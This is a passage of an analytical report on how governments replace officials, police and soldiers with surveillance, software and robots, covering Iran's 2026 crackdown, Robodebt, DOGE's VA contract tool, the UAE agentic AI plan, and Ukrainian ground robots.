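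The blackout also worked against encrypted messages, because police who cannot read protesters' messages can still prevent their delivery if the government is willing to block everyone else's. It hurt online shops, banks and hospitals, and Prakash expected the damage to force the government to restore some service eventually. The shutdown nevertheless lasted about five months, a period that included a war with the United States and Israel, and the UN mission called it the longest nationwide shutdown on record. The government was willing to accept the damage, though more precise filtering would have let it silence its opponents with less harm to the economy.

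Some Iranians still had Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. The government's ability to block it depended on how good its jammers were compared with SpaceX's equipment. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a terminal uses, so the terminal can't pick out the satellite's signal. Experts described Iran's jammers as military-grade, and Starlink traffic was heavily disrupted. But Mahsa Alimardani of Witness, a human rights organisation, said in mid-January that jamming had not stopped people from connecting, and that the authorities were therefore confiscating terminals. Only a minority of Iranians had one, and access in small towns was very limited. The government could make up for gaps in its jamming by searching homes.

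Phone-location records are also an old tool. A mobile operator can log which mast each phone connects to and when, so a government with access to these logs can list the phones near a protest with an ordinary database search. ARTICLE 19, a British free-expression group that studied Iran's network, says the government has ways to make service providers share data, so the police could probably trace protesters this way. There is better evidence that officers at checkpoints inspected people's phones by hand in January.

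Iran's plans and purchases make it likely that some of the arrests involved face matching, but they do not show how many. Iran has the cameras, and its officials have long wanted the software. Tehran and Kashan held conferences in 2017 on "Safe City", a concept from China's Huawei that combines smart cameras with facial recognition, according to Alhurra's *Iranian Repression, with a Chinese Flavor*. Iranian officials had also publicised plans to use face recognition against dissent, according to a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cited by the American Foreign Policy Council. There is also an unverified claim that the security forces used Russian face-matching software. If it is true, Iran had a second foreign supplier for a technology it could already buy from China.

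In most accounts of particular arrests, people identified the suspects. In a police video that CNN described, a drone operator looked into windows to find residents chanting against Khamenei, and officers then marked the buildings with stickers and arrested some of the residents. State-linked media reported the arrest of 33 people whom they accused of organising on Instagram and Telegram. The government's adversaries could also use the cameras against it, as Israel did with hacked ones in Tehran.

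### Where the equipment came from

Iran could get all of this without being near the AI frontier, because foreign companies sell the equipment. ARTICLE 19's *Tightening the Net: China's Infrastructure of Oppression in Iran* (February 2026) traces Chinese assistance back to at least 2010, according to Iran International's summary, *China's digital playbook helps shape Iran's online repression* (2026). Chinese companies supplied cameras and equipment for filtering and managing internet traffic, including tools for deep packet inspection. These tools examine the contents of traffic as well as its destination, so they can detect and block a particular app or VPN.

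ZTE and Huawei offered the inspection technology, and the camera makers Hikvision and Tiandy supplied surveillance equipment, according to Red Pepper's *Chinese Spy Tech Behind Iran's Internet Iron Grip, Report Reveals*. Tiandy also sells facial recognition and supplies branches of the Revolutionary Guards. Other researchers describe additional devices from small Chinese makers, but outsiders know little about what these devices can do.

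China's contribution to the blackout itself is harder to establish. Michael Caster, a co-author of the ARTICLE 19 report, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that there was "no smoking gun" for China's role in building the National Information Network. In RFE/RL's *Chinese Tech Offers Blueprint For Iran's Digital Crackdown, New Report Says*, he argues largely from timing. In 2010 Iran took its first real steps towards the network, news emerged of the first large Chinese transfers, and Beijing published its case for state control of the internet. The timing suggests that Iran learned from China, but Iran could have built much of the network with ordinary telecoms equipment. Sanctions have since made transfers harder, and Caster accepts that it is unclear which Chinese tools the network uses now.

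Russia's role is mostly inferred. Russian forces have used similar jammers in Ukraine, and Prakash concludes from this that Moscow and Tehran may be sharing information and systems. Caster believes that Russia, China and Iran exchange techniques, and he points to Chinese research on how to block satellite internet completely in a war over Taiwan. ARTICLE 19 did not confirm that China was directly involved in disrupting Starlink. Jamming is the only tool in the crackdown for which Iran may have needed help from a state with advanced military technology.

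Iran is one of many buyers. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja and colleagues, found that China is more likely than other countries to export facial recognition, and that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. AI imports from the United States show no such bias towards these regimes. Police in Chinese prefectures similarly bought software after local protests. Iran only partly fits the pattern. Its first large Chinese deals were reported a year after the mass protests of 2009, but it had been discussing a national network for several years before that.

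Other governments also buy censorship tools. The Chinese company Geedge Networks has sold devices for monitoring internet traffic to Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Myanmar and Ethiopia. Jurre van Bergen, a researcher at Amnesty, warns that it is hard to find out what such devices do, and that governments may find it cheaper to block domain names. If he is right, some buyers pay for advanced inspection equipment and use it for a job that much simpler technology can do.

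Elected governments use surveillance technology on protesters too. *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026), published in October by the British campaign group Privacy International, takes its examples of authoritarian uses of facial recognition from Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and the United Kingdom. Russian police use it to keep past protesters from joining new protests, according to CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups. In India, police parked vans with 360-degree cameras at recent youth protests and compared faces in the crowd with police databases. The Human Rights Foundation reports that two court cases now seek to have that surveillance declared unconstitutional and the data destroyed. A protester identified in Delhi may therefore get a court hearing on the software itself, while Iranian courts sentenced some protesters to death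 within weeks of their arrest.

### Why the government needed willing forces

About fifteen years of buying Chinese surveillance equipment did not prevent Iran's largest demonstrations since 1979. The protests might have come sooner or been larger without the equipment, but nobody has measured its effect in Iran as Beraja and colleagues did in China. Face matching or phone records may also have led to many of the later arrests, but even then the equipment would have helped mainly after the shootings had emptied the streets.

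The government needed many people who would use force. HRANA recorded protests in 201 cities over the month. If each city needed only 200 armed men, that would be about 40,000, before counting staff for checkpoints, hospitals and prisons. HRANA also counted 42,324 arrests, or about 1,400 a day, and officers had to find, transport, guard and question each person. Any of the people doing this work could have refused, and some faced danger themselves. HRANA's late-January count of the dead included 214 people on the government's side.

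The crackdown suppressed the crowds but, as Svolik's work would suggest, it relied on armed men who could have turned on the government. Cameras can help a ruler find deserters but cannot make a unit fire. Automated weapons might one day reduce a ruler's dependence on such men, although accounts from January describe people doing the shooting.

The government's advantage over the crowds was so large that it could put down the protests with rifles and a blackout, without better technology than other states had. Only Starlink made the outcome depend partly on a foreign rival's equipment. American pressure may have briefly restrained the government. After President Trump threatened strong action if Iran executed protesters, the White House said in mid-January that Iran had halted 800 planned executions, a number Tehran did not confirm. The executions of protesters that the UN mission counted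 began in March.

There were few street protests for about five weeks after the shootings. On 21 February, at the start of a new semester, students at several universities began protesting again, while the authorities were still restricting the internet.

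## Software in place of officials: Australia, the United States and the United Arab Emirates

Iran's government needed tens of thousands of people to carry out its crackdown. Governments also depend on officials who assess benefit claims, check contracts and issue licences, and who may object when they think an instruction is wrong. Software can take over part of this work. How good it has to be depends on the task and on how many mistakes the people in charge will accept.

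### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme to recover money it believed it had overpaid to welfare recipients, going back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme used no AI. It relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which APRA, the country's banking and insurance regulator, summarises the official inquiry.

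Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The scheme's software divided the tax office's annual income figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If that was more than the person had reported, the software calculated a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year and then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she receives a benefit of A$500 and correctly reports that she has earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, which is simpler than the real rules. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software works out that each payment should have been

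500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

It therefore claims back A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The method is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people with casual or seasonal jobs, who are among the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Payslips would have exposed the mistake, but the department left recipients to find them, sometimes years later. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that some could not answer the letters because of disability or distress. Private agencies collected some of the debts. In *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee estimated that the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each.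 The scheme had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

The Robodebt scheme was under heavy criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but each decision applied to only one person's debt, and the software kept running. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. According to the library record of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called the method "patently unreliable" in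 a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

The Prime Minister's statement lists public servants among those whose concerns ministers dismissed or ignored. An official who works out debts by hand can refuse to sign a doubtful one. Once software calculates the debts, even with arithmetic as simple as dividing by 26, ministers no longer need an official's agreement in each case, so they can more easily ignore public servants' objections.

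### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk ran in its first months, used AI to review contracts, a job that requires some understanding of text. In February 2025, an executive order by President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, says it has 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer whom DOGE sent there, put the number at 90,000. If an official could review 20 contracts a day, reviewing 90,000 in 30 days would take 150 officials working every day. On his second day, Lavingia, who had never worked in health care or government, used AI to help write the first version of a tool to review the contracts.

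ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged. An OpenAI model first extracted details from each contract, such as its number and total value. In a second pass, the model labelled a contract "munchable" if it judged that the VA could do without it. Its instructions were to spare direct patient care and to flag vaguely defined "soft services" and work that VA staff could do themselves. They did not explain how the VA operates or which contracts federal law requires.

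The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, a total of $37 billion, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A public database held the correct figures. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, because Lavingia had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI had models that could take in more than 50 times as much text.

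Other errors came from the instructions. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because the service was several steps removed from patient care. It flagged another contract as administrative after finding no information about it. That contract paid for the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. ProPublica also noticed that every clarification DOGE had made in response to past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

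A better model could have read each contract to the end and would probably have copied its value correctly, but it would still have lacked facts that no contract contains. The tool marked more than 500 contracts for cancellation on the grounds that VA staff could take over the work. Whether staff could do so depended on who worked at the VA, which had a hiring freeze at the time.

VA employees had the formal power to overrule the tool. Lavingia said that he gave them the list and that no contract ended without human review, and the VA's press secretary said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff who wanted to save a contract sometimes had only a few hours to make the case, and one email limited them to 255 characters. If the later reviews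 worked the same way, the tool could flag a contract by mistake much more easily than staff could get the flag removed.

The tool's effect remains unclear. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of these on DOGE's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, nobody had disclosed that AI was used to choose contracts. After the investigation appeared, Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that because the VA refused to give details, there was no reason to be confident it had checked whether the cancelled contracts were wasteful.

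Lavingia published a version of the code in late March, and contractors wrote to him to ask how to keep their contracts. Anyone who read the code could see that it considered only a contract's opening pages and that the words "direct patient care" might help. A contractor could therefore have put those words on the first page at the next renewal. Like protesters who move to encrypted messages, contractors could with little effort have raised the level of AI needed to review the contracts.

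### What a mistake costs the ruler

Robodebt and the VA tool made mistakes that a careful official would have caught, and those in charge used them anyway. A simple comparison of costs explains why this can make sense to them. Suppose an official costs c for each decision and makes mistakes at a rate e₀, while software costs m and makes mistakes at a rate e. If each mistake costs the ruler h, software is cheaper when

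m + e × h < c + e₀ × h, or e < e₀ + (c − m) / h.

The right-hand side is the highest error rate the ruler will tolerate from the software. This threshold depends on what an error costs the ruler, which may be far less than it costs the person affected. In an invented example, an official costs $50 a decision and gets 2% wrong, while software costs $1 a decision. The example illustrates how widely the threshold can vary.

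| Cost of each mistake to the ruler | Highest error rate at which software is cheaper |
|---|---|
| $100 | 51% |
| $1,000 | 6.9% |
| $10,000 | 2.5% |

Software that is wrong half the time can still be worth using if its mistakes do the government little harm, but it has to be nearly as accurate as the official if they do a lot. Courts, elections, newspapers and strikes all raise h, the harm a mistake does to the government, so a government that can ignore them can use less accurate software for the same job. Robodebt's mistakes did ministers little harm until a court ruling and a class action. A mistake can even bring in money, since people sometimes pay debts they do not owe. In that case h is negative, and the software is worth using to the government at any error rate.

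A ruler who distrusts officials will accept still more mistakes from software. If avoiding officials is worth another $100 per decision to the ruler, the tolerable error rate in the middle row rises from 6.9% to 16.9%.

Taking something away also requires less of software than providing it. Someone who has to cancel several hundred contracts only needs a long enough list, and any contract the software wrongly spares can be cancelled in the next round. The harm from a wrong cancellation may not appear until, for example, a lift breaks. The VA, however, decides more than two million disability claims a year, and at an error rate of 5% more than 100,000 veterans would get a wrong decision. In March 2025 a senior official told DOGE in an email that an automation pilot had processed 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, against an average of 130 days, and that the aim was to reach 30% and then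 go further. The official measured success in days, but faster decisions are worth much less if more of them are wrong.

### The Emirates' plan for AI agents

The United Arab Emirates wants AI to deliver public services to people who will notice if it fails. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to *agentic AI* within two years. Agentic AI carries out a series of steps by itself, such as checking a record, filling in a form and paying a fee. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making", and says that ministers' performance assessments will depend on how well and how fast they adopt it.

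The wording has since become less ambitious. In November 2026 the cabinet approved a strategy that aims to move 50% of operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI", according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), by the state news agency WAM. Officials may mean the same thing by both phrases, but a service in which AI drafts a decision and an official makes it would satisfy only the November version. The strategy also aims to at least halve the time that government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%. WAM's account gives no current error rate, so it is impossible to tell how accurate the services would then be.

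Under the rules in Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, a team headed by the minister carries out the change in each ministry, sets the targets and chooses the indicators that measure it. A minister whose assessment depends on adoption therefore has a reason to start with the easiest services and to count progress generously. Chinese local officials have a similar incentive to make their districts look stable, and in both countries the leadership could receive reports that are more favourable than the facts.

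By late November 2026, the federal government had delivered much less than half. Its first four agents, launched in May, deal with procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* suggests that they mostly help staff. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for the employee who answers the customer. In October the government opened a laboratory where ministries can develop and test agents before release.

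The main public product is Mira, an assistant that is supposed to complete transactions for people who type or speak to it. It will open in stages from March 2027, starting with services such as passport renewal, and officials say it will cover every government service before the end of that year. Users will review their details and confirm some steps, and certain procedures will still need an official, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026). Asking users to check their details is an easy way to catch mistakes, because someone renewing a passport has the facts to hand and good reason to get them right. Robodebt also left the checking to the public, but it asked people about pay from years earlier and used the averaged figure if they did not reply or could not find the evidence.

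The governments of individual emirates run several of the most advanced services. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences and medical appointments before they expire, without a request. TAMM has 3.8 million users and processes 95% of requests "using AI", which could mean anything from sorting them to deciding them. In July, Ajman completed what it called the country's first trade licence renewal by agentic AI. Dubai's electricity and water authority says it made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in under 90 days. All of these claims come from the authorities or the state news agency, and none includes an error rate.

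The Emirati programme needs AI that gets ordinary cases right almost every time. The Emirates does not have to be ahead in AI, because a shopkeeper in Ajman gets a trade licence equally quickly whether or not another country has better software. It can also buy much of what it needs. WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services are among the nine companies that will train federal staff. Emirati leaders still talk about the programme as a race. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said that governments that fall behind risk a widening capability gap.

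### Success half the time and success almost every time

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how far apart these two standards are. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete on half of its attempts, and its 80% horizon is the length it is expected to complete on four attempts in five.

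When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, it put the 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under 2 hours to over 20. The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, so even by this modest standard of reliability, the model was dependable only on jobs of less than half an hour. Newer models do better on both measures, but the gap between the two horizons matters more here than the exact figures.

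Even 80% is far too low for most government services. METR assumes that the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer, which gives the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × ln(H / t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply the chance falls. For Opus 4.5, H is 289 minutes, and the 80% horizon of 27 minutes makes k about 0.58. Extending the same curve to a success rate of 95% gives a task of about 2 minutes, and 99% gives about 7 seconds. METR did not publish these last two figures, and they are probably too pessimistic, because a model's failures on short tasks may come from a few unusually hard ones. But they do suggest how quickly the manageable job shrinks when a government cannot afford many mistakes.

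Routine official work differs from METR's tasks in ways that make it easier to automate. A licence renewal follows the same steps each time, and ordinary code can check that the applicant has paid the fee and has a valid tenancy contract. The AI has to understand the request and choose the right procedure, while older software does the rest. A tax audit has few such checks, and the taxpayer may dispute the result. The Emirates may therefore reach its target of 50% by counting renewals and bookings long before AI can be trusted with the harder half.

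### Six systems in six countries

AI does not need to be dependable to help a government control people. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems to find the features that enabled authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or punishing people before they act. They traced each system through ten stages, from idea to current use, using audits, procurement notices, journalism and leaked material.

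| System | Use | Feature that enabled abuse or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras, United States | Reading number plates | Police can give vague reasons for searches, and some linked databases are out of date |
| Facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Finding suspects in the street | Officers have wide discretion and no specific law limits them |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | In tests, wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch citizens |
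| Lavender, Israel | Recommending people in Gaza as military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each check, despite a 10% error rate |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Identifying supposed security threats | Combines police data with medical, utility and other records |
| Sfera, Moscow | Metro payment by face | Police used it to detain protesters |

Sania and colleagues conclude that the harm does not "depend on highly capable models", and none of the enabling features they list requires frontier AI. Most are not technical advances. Joining up databases, for example, takes access and political will. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services from its limits, and that exemption does not depend on how well Sfera matched faces. Software that classifies people by ethnicity, which the Xinjiang system uses on camera images,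 does need machine learning, but the technology is mature. Even there, according to investigators, the system used simple rules to make its most serious decision, whom to detain.

Of these features, over-reliance on automated decisions seems the most likely to worsen with better AI. Lavender's analysts had good reason to check its output, since about one identification in ten was wrong. If a better system were wrong one time in a thousand, its users would probably check even less, and the remaining victims would find it harder to persuade anyone that it was wrong.

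Democracies and autocracies had the same kinds of feature, though not in the same mix. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, points out that control of information and preemptive action against people stood out in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that existed mainly on paper were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones. The VA's contract review may also have had safeguards mainly on paper, if staff could object only in a sentence or two to someone they could not identify.

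Six cases cannot establish how common these features are, and Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public information in English. They left the question of what prevents abuse for later work. None of the six systems was a frontier model, so the comparison shows that governments can do a great deal of harm without one. It does not show how much more harm a frontier model would allow.

Only one of the six has formally closed. Amsterdam piloted SlimmeCheck, published the results and abandoned the tool after a series of bias audits. SlimmeCheck was more sophisticated than Robodebt, but the city still decided that it made too many errors.

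## Robots in place of soldiers and police

Soldiers who refuse to attack can decide who governs, as a few hundred did in Moscow in August 1991, whereas an official who refuses to sign a doubtful debt notice protects one person.

### The refusal in Moscow

On 19 August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, announced that they had taken power. They had confined the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday home in Crimea, and they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, resisted from the parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered around it. The plotters planned for the KGB's anti-terrorist unit, Alpha, to lead an assault on the building in the early hours of 21 August.

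Alpha had the training to take the building, but its officers expected a massacre and the unit did not attack. Accounts differ on who refused first and whether the plotters ever gave the final order. Other commanders also held back, and some tank crews had already gone over to Yeltsin. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. Later that morning the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city, and the coup collapsed the same day.

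Conscience was probably not the only motive. In January 1991, Alpha had helped to storm the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, where 14 civilians died, and leaders in Moscow had denied responsibility. The men had reason to fear that the plotters would blame them if the coup failed, and by the second night it looked likely to fail. Crowds cannot rely on soldiers to refuse orders. Alpha had obeyed in Vilnius, and enough of Iran's forces fired in January 2026 to empty the streets.

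*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even an unreliable check of this kind helps tie governments to their populations. The paper describes two ways this works. A government cannot do too much harm to its police, spies and soldiers, or to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole units or individually.

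AI could weaken both constraints by doing the apparatus's work, and it could help the state break up unrest before it becomes dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. They apply the same reasoning to armies, since governments that needed many willing soldiers had reason to grant political rights.

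These are claims about what would follow if machines did the work of soldiers and police. The best evidence of how much of that work they can do comes from Ukraine, which has strong reasons to use them. Its army is tens of thousands of trained infantry short of what it needs to fill its 150 line brigades, according to *Роботи замість піхоти* ("Robots instead of infantry"; Axe 2026).

### What Ukraine's ground robots do

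Russian drones have made roads near the front so dangerous that ordinary vehicles can no longer use them to bring in supplies or take out the wounded. Ukraine instead uses unmanned ground vehicles, small wheeled or tracked machines that an operator usually steers by remote control. A soldier can carry about 20 kg over any significant distance, while these robots carry 200 to 600 kg, according to TechRadar's *'UGVs are the new future of warfare'*. They cost about $30,000 on average, or $50,000 with a machine gun.

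Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 19,969 in July, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET. The October total was 31,398, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). These counts include only successful missions, which units log in the army's software to earn points they can spend on equipment. The points give units good reason to record every run, so better record-keeping may account for part of the increase, but the rise is too steady and too large for that to be the only cause.

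The Kyiv Independent describes the vast majority of missions by Ukraine's ground robots as simple logistics runs, though the robots also evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, scout, launch drones and attack. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) puts their share of medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%. So the robots have mainly replaced drivers and porters, and much less often riflemen.

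Aerial drones do far more of the fighting. In November 2025 they flew over 304,000 missions, against nearly 2,000 for ground robots, according to *War robotics* by Yehorov, who chairs the supervisory board of a robotics company. UA.News' *New Record* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces claimed to have killed 7,354 Russian soldiers and wounded 12,671 in November 2026. Together these make up 29% of the 68,104 Russian losses that Ukraine counted that month. Both counts are Ukraine's own, and armies at war tend to overestimate enemy losses. But even if the true figure were half as high, a force that attacks from a distance would still be doing a large part of the killing.

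Remotely controlled weapons still need human operators. TechRadar quotes Oleg Fedoryshyn of the manufacturer DevDroid saying that an operator can control an area from a safe place 50 km away and hand over to a colleague. Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) reports that the defence ministry describes a sustained need for trained operators.

In November 2026, soldiers of a National Guard regiment reported what they called the world's first combat mission by an AI-driven ground robot, which drove itself nearly 20 km. By their account, the AI lets operators watch for mines and ambushes instead of steering, and keeps the robot moving if its connection fails. This reduces the operator's work, but the soldiers still chose the route and scanned it with a laser beforehand.

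### Assaults without infantry

There are few reports of robots taking or holding positions without infantry, and most come from the units that carried out the operations. The first dates from December 2024. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024), a Ukrainian brigade's spokesperson said that robots without infantry had destroyed Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, but did not specify the date or the positions.

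Dehtyarov, speaking for the Khartiia Brigade, told the broadcaster Espreso that nobody was on that section of the front during the attack. Behind it, a hundred or more operators, crew members, cover troops and logistics staff coordinated dozens of machines. Participants told United24 Media that the force included flying drones and ground robots, and that all the operators stayed in constant contact. They had rehearsed the assault three times, and an officer who advised them told the Kyiv Independent that he had not expected it to succeed. Dehtyarov said the aim was to test ideas about the Russian positions and create good conditions for Ukrainian soldiers, who would still have to advance afterwards.

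*'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026), a CNN report, describes two Russian soldiers raising their hands and following orders from ground robots and drones during the capture of a position in summer 2025. Mykola Zinkevych, whose unit in the Third Separate Assault Brigade ran the operation, says it was the first of its kind and that nobody fired a shot. CNN says this is hard to corroborate. President Zelensky later made a similar claim, apparently about the same operation.

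The same brigade's parent corps says that late in 2025 a single robot with a machine gun held off Russian troops for 45 days. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, reports that the robot needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. If the account is accurate, a robot can hold a position in place of a soldier, as long as people can reach it or bring it back for servicing. The claim rests on the word of the corps, which has an interest in promoting its robots.

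The largest reported robot assault, near Lyman in late October 2026, seems to have failed. Pro-Russian channels published video of an attack by 28 machines, 20 with grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges, and said Russian drones had stopped them. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) found no confirmation from the Ukrainian command as of 6 November and could not establish whether infantry took part. Axe treats the attack as confirmed, but says that it apparently failed and that the video does not show whether any robot got close enough to attack.

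Robots have had more success alongside soldiers. In Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in the same area that ended in mid-October, heavy drones carried armed robots behind Russian positions, and other robots cleared obstacles for the infantry. The corps commander says his forces retook 277 square kilometres. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, the retired Australian general Mick Ryan (2026) sees the campaign as proof that robots have become part of offensive operations, but stresses that they supported infantry and other forces rather than replacing them. The Third Brigade aims to replace only about 30% of its infantry.

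### From watching to arresting

Soldiers and police do several jobs to keep a population under control, and machines are much better at some than at others. The list is ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to automate.

| Task | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a street | Cameras or drones, and software that searches the footage | Largely automated |
| Identifying people already on file | Face matching, phone records, databases | Largely automated, though officers check the results |
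| Blocking a street | Staying in place while people try to push past, cover the cameras or tip the machine over | Possible with remote-controlled armed robots if the ruler will let them fire, but police officers still do it |
| Arresting someone | Catching, restraining, searching and transporting a person who may resist | People do it |
| Holding a town | All of these in every district, for months | People do it, with help from machines |

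Shooting is missing from the list because it comes out of order. Killing someone with a remote-controlled weapon is technically much easier than arresting them, since to make an arrest the machine must use enough force, but not too much, on a moving body. Zinkevych's robots did not have to do this, because the Russians surrendered and walked out on their own. Iran's forces made tens of thousands of arrests in January 2026, and no machine in use in Ukraine could have arrested even one person determined to get away.

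A government that wants to jail its opponents needs far better machines than one that is willing to shoot them. Ruthless governments can therefore use less capable robots, just as governments indifferent to mistakes could use less capable software for welfare and contracts. But they still have to hold ground. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told CNN that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry.

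### How many people remain

An old planning rule gives a rough idea of how many people coercion takes. It calls for 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, and the US Army and Marine Corps cited it as a common minimum in their counterinsurgency manual of 2006. For a country of 90 million people, about the size of Iran, this means

90,000,000 × 20 / 1,000 = 1.8 million.

If machines take over half the work, 900,000 people remain. If they take over nine-tenths, 180,000 remain, which is still more than many countries have in their armies. These numbers assume that the machines need nobody to run them. If a is the share of the work that machines take over, and s is the number of staff they need for each person they replace, the number of people required is

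1.8 million × (1 − a + a × s).

| Staff for each person replaced | Half automated | Nine-tenths automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900,000 | 180,000 |
| 0.1 | 990,000 | 342,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,350,000 | 990,000 |
| 2 | 2,700,000 | 3,420,000 |

The last row is based on Lyptsi, which took a hundred people for about 50 machines, or two people per machine. If each machine replaced one soldier, automation at that ratio would increase the number of people a ruler needs. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, since Lyptsi was a first attempt and an ordinary assault also needs planners, drivers and cover. But it shows why the number of staff behind each machine matters as much as the number of machines. Robots that drive themselves could lower s, which must be well below one for automation to help a ruler much.

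Critics object that the 20-per-1,000 rule rests on a small number of past campaigns and that 20 is not a real threshold. Planners meant the rule for campaigns against armed insurgents, and in quiet times most governments manage with a few police officers per 1,000 people. Even Iran's crackdown may have needed far fewer than 1.8 million, since the rough figure of 40,000 armed men is one forty-fifth of that. A different ratio would change every figure in the table but not the proportions between them.

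Whether the remaining people could stop a ruler by refusing depends on what the machines can do without them. Suppose machines take over nine-tenths of the work of an army of 1.8 million, leaving 180,000 people, and one in ten of those people refuses to take part. If the machines can carry on without them, the ruler loses only 1% of the force. If the machines depend on the staff for orders, repairs and ammunition, those 18,000 people could stop up to a tenth of the force. Without machines, it would take 180,000 people to do that. Automation can therefore make each refusal count for more when the machines depend on people. Alpha's refusal in 1991 also counted for more because the plotters had no other unit as well suited to the attack.

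But a smaller force is also easier to keep loyal. A ruler who needs 1.8 million people has to recruit one inhabitant in 50, including many with friends or relatives in the crowd. If 180,000 are enough, that falls to one in 500, and the ruler can pay them better and choose them more carefully.

Remote control may make refusal less likely and less effective even before it reduces the number of people needed. In Moscow, people climbed onto the tanks and argued with the crews, which they could not have done with an operator 50 km away. Elke Schwarz, who studies military technology at Queen Mary University of London, told TechRadar's source that applying force from a distance risks lowering the threshold for using it. She was talking about war, but the risk seems at least as great for a police operator who is in no danger from an unarmed crowd. The shift system that Fedoryshyn described as a convenience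 would also let a commander take minutes to replace an operator who refuses. To stop an attack, the whole shift and most of the next one might have to refuse.

### New people to depend on

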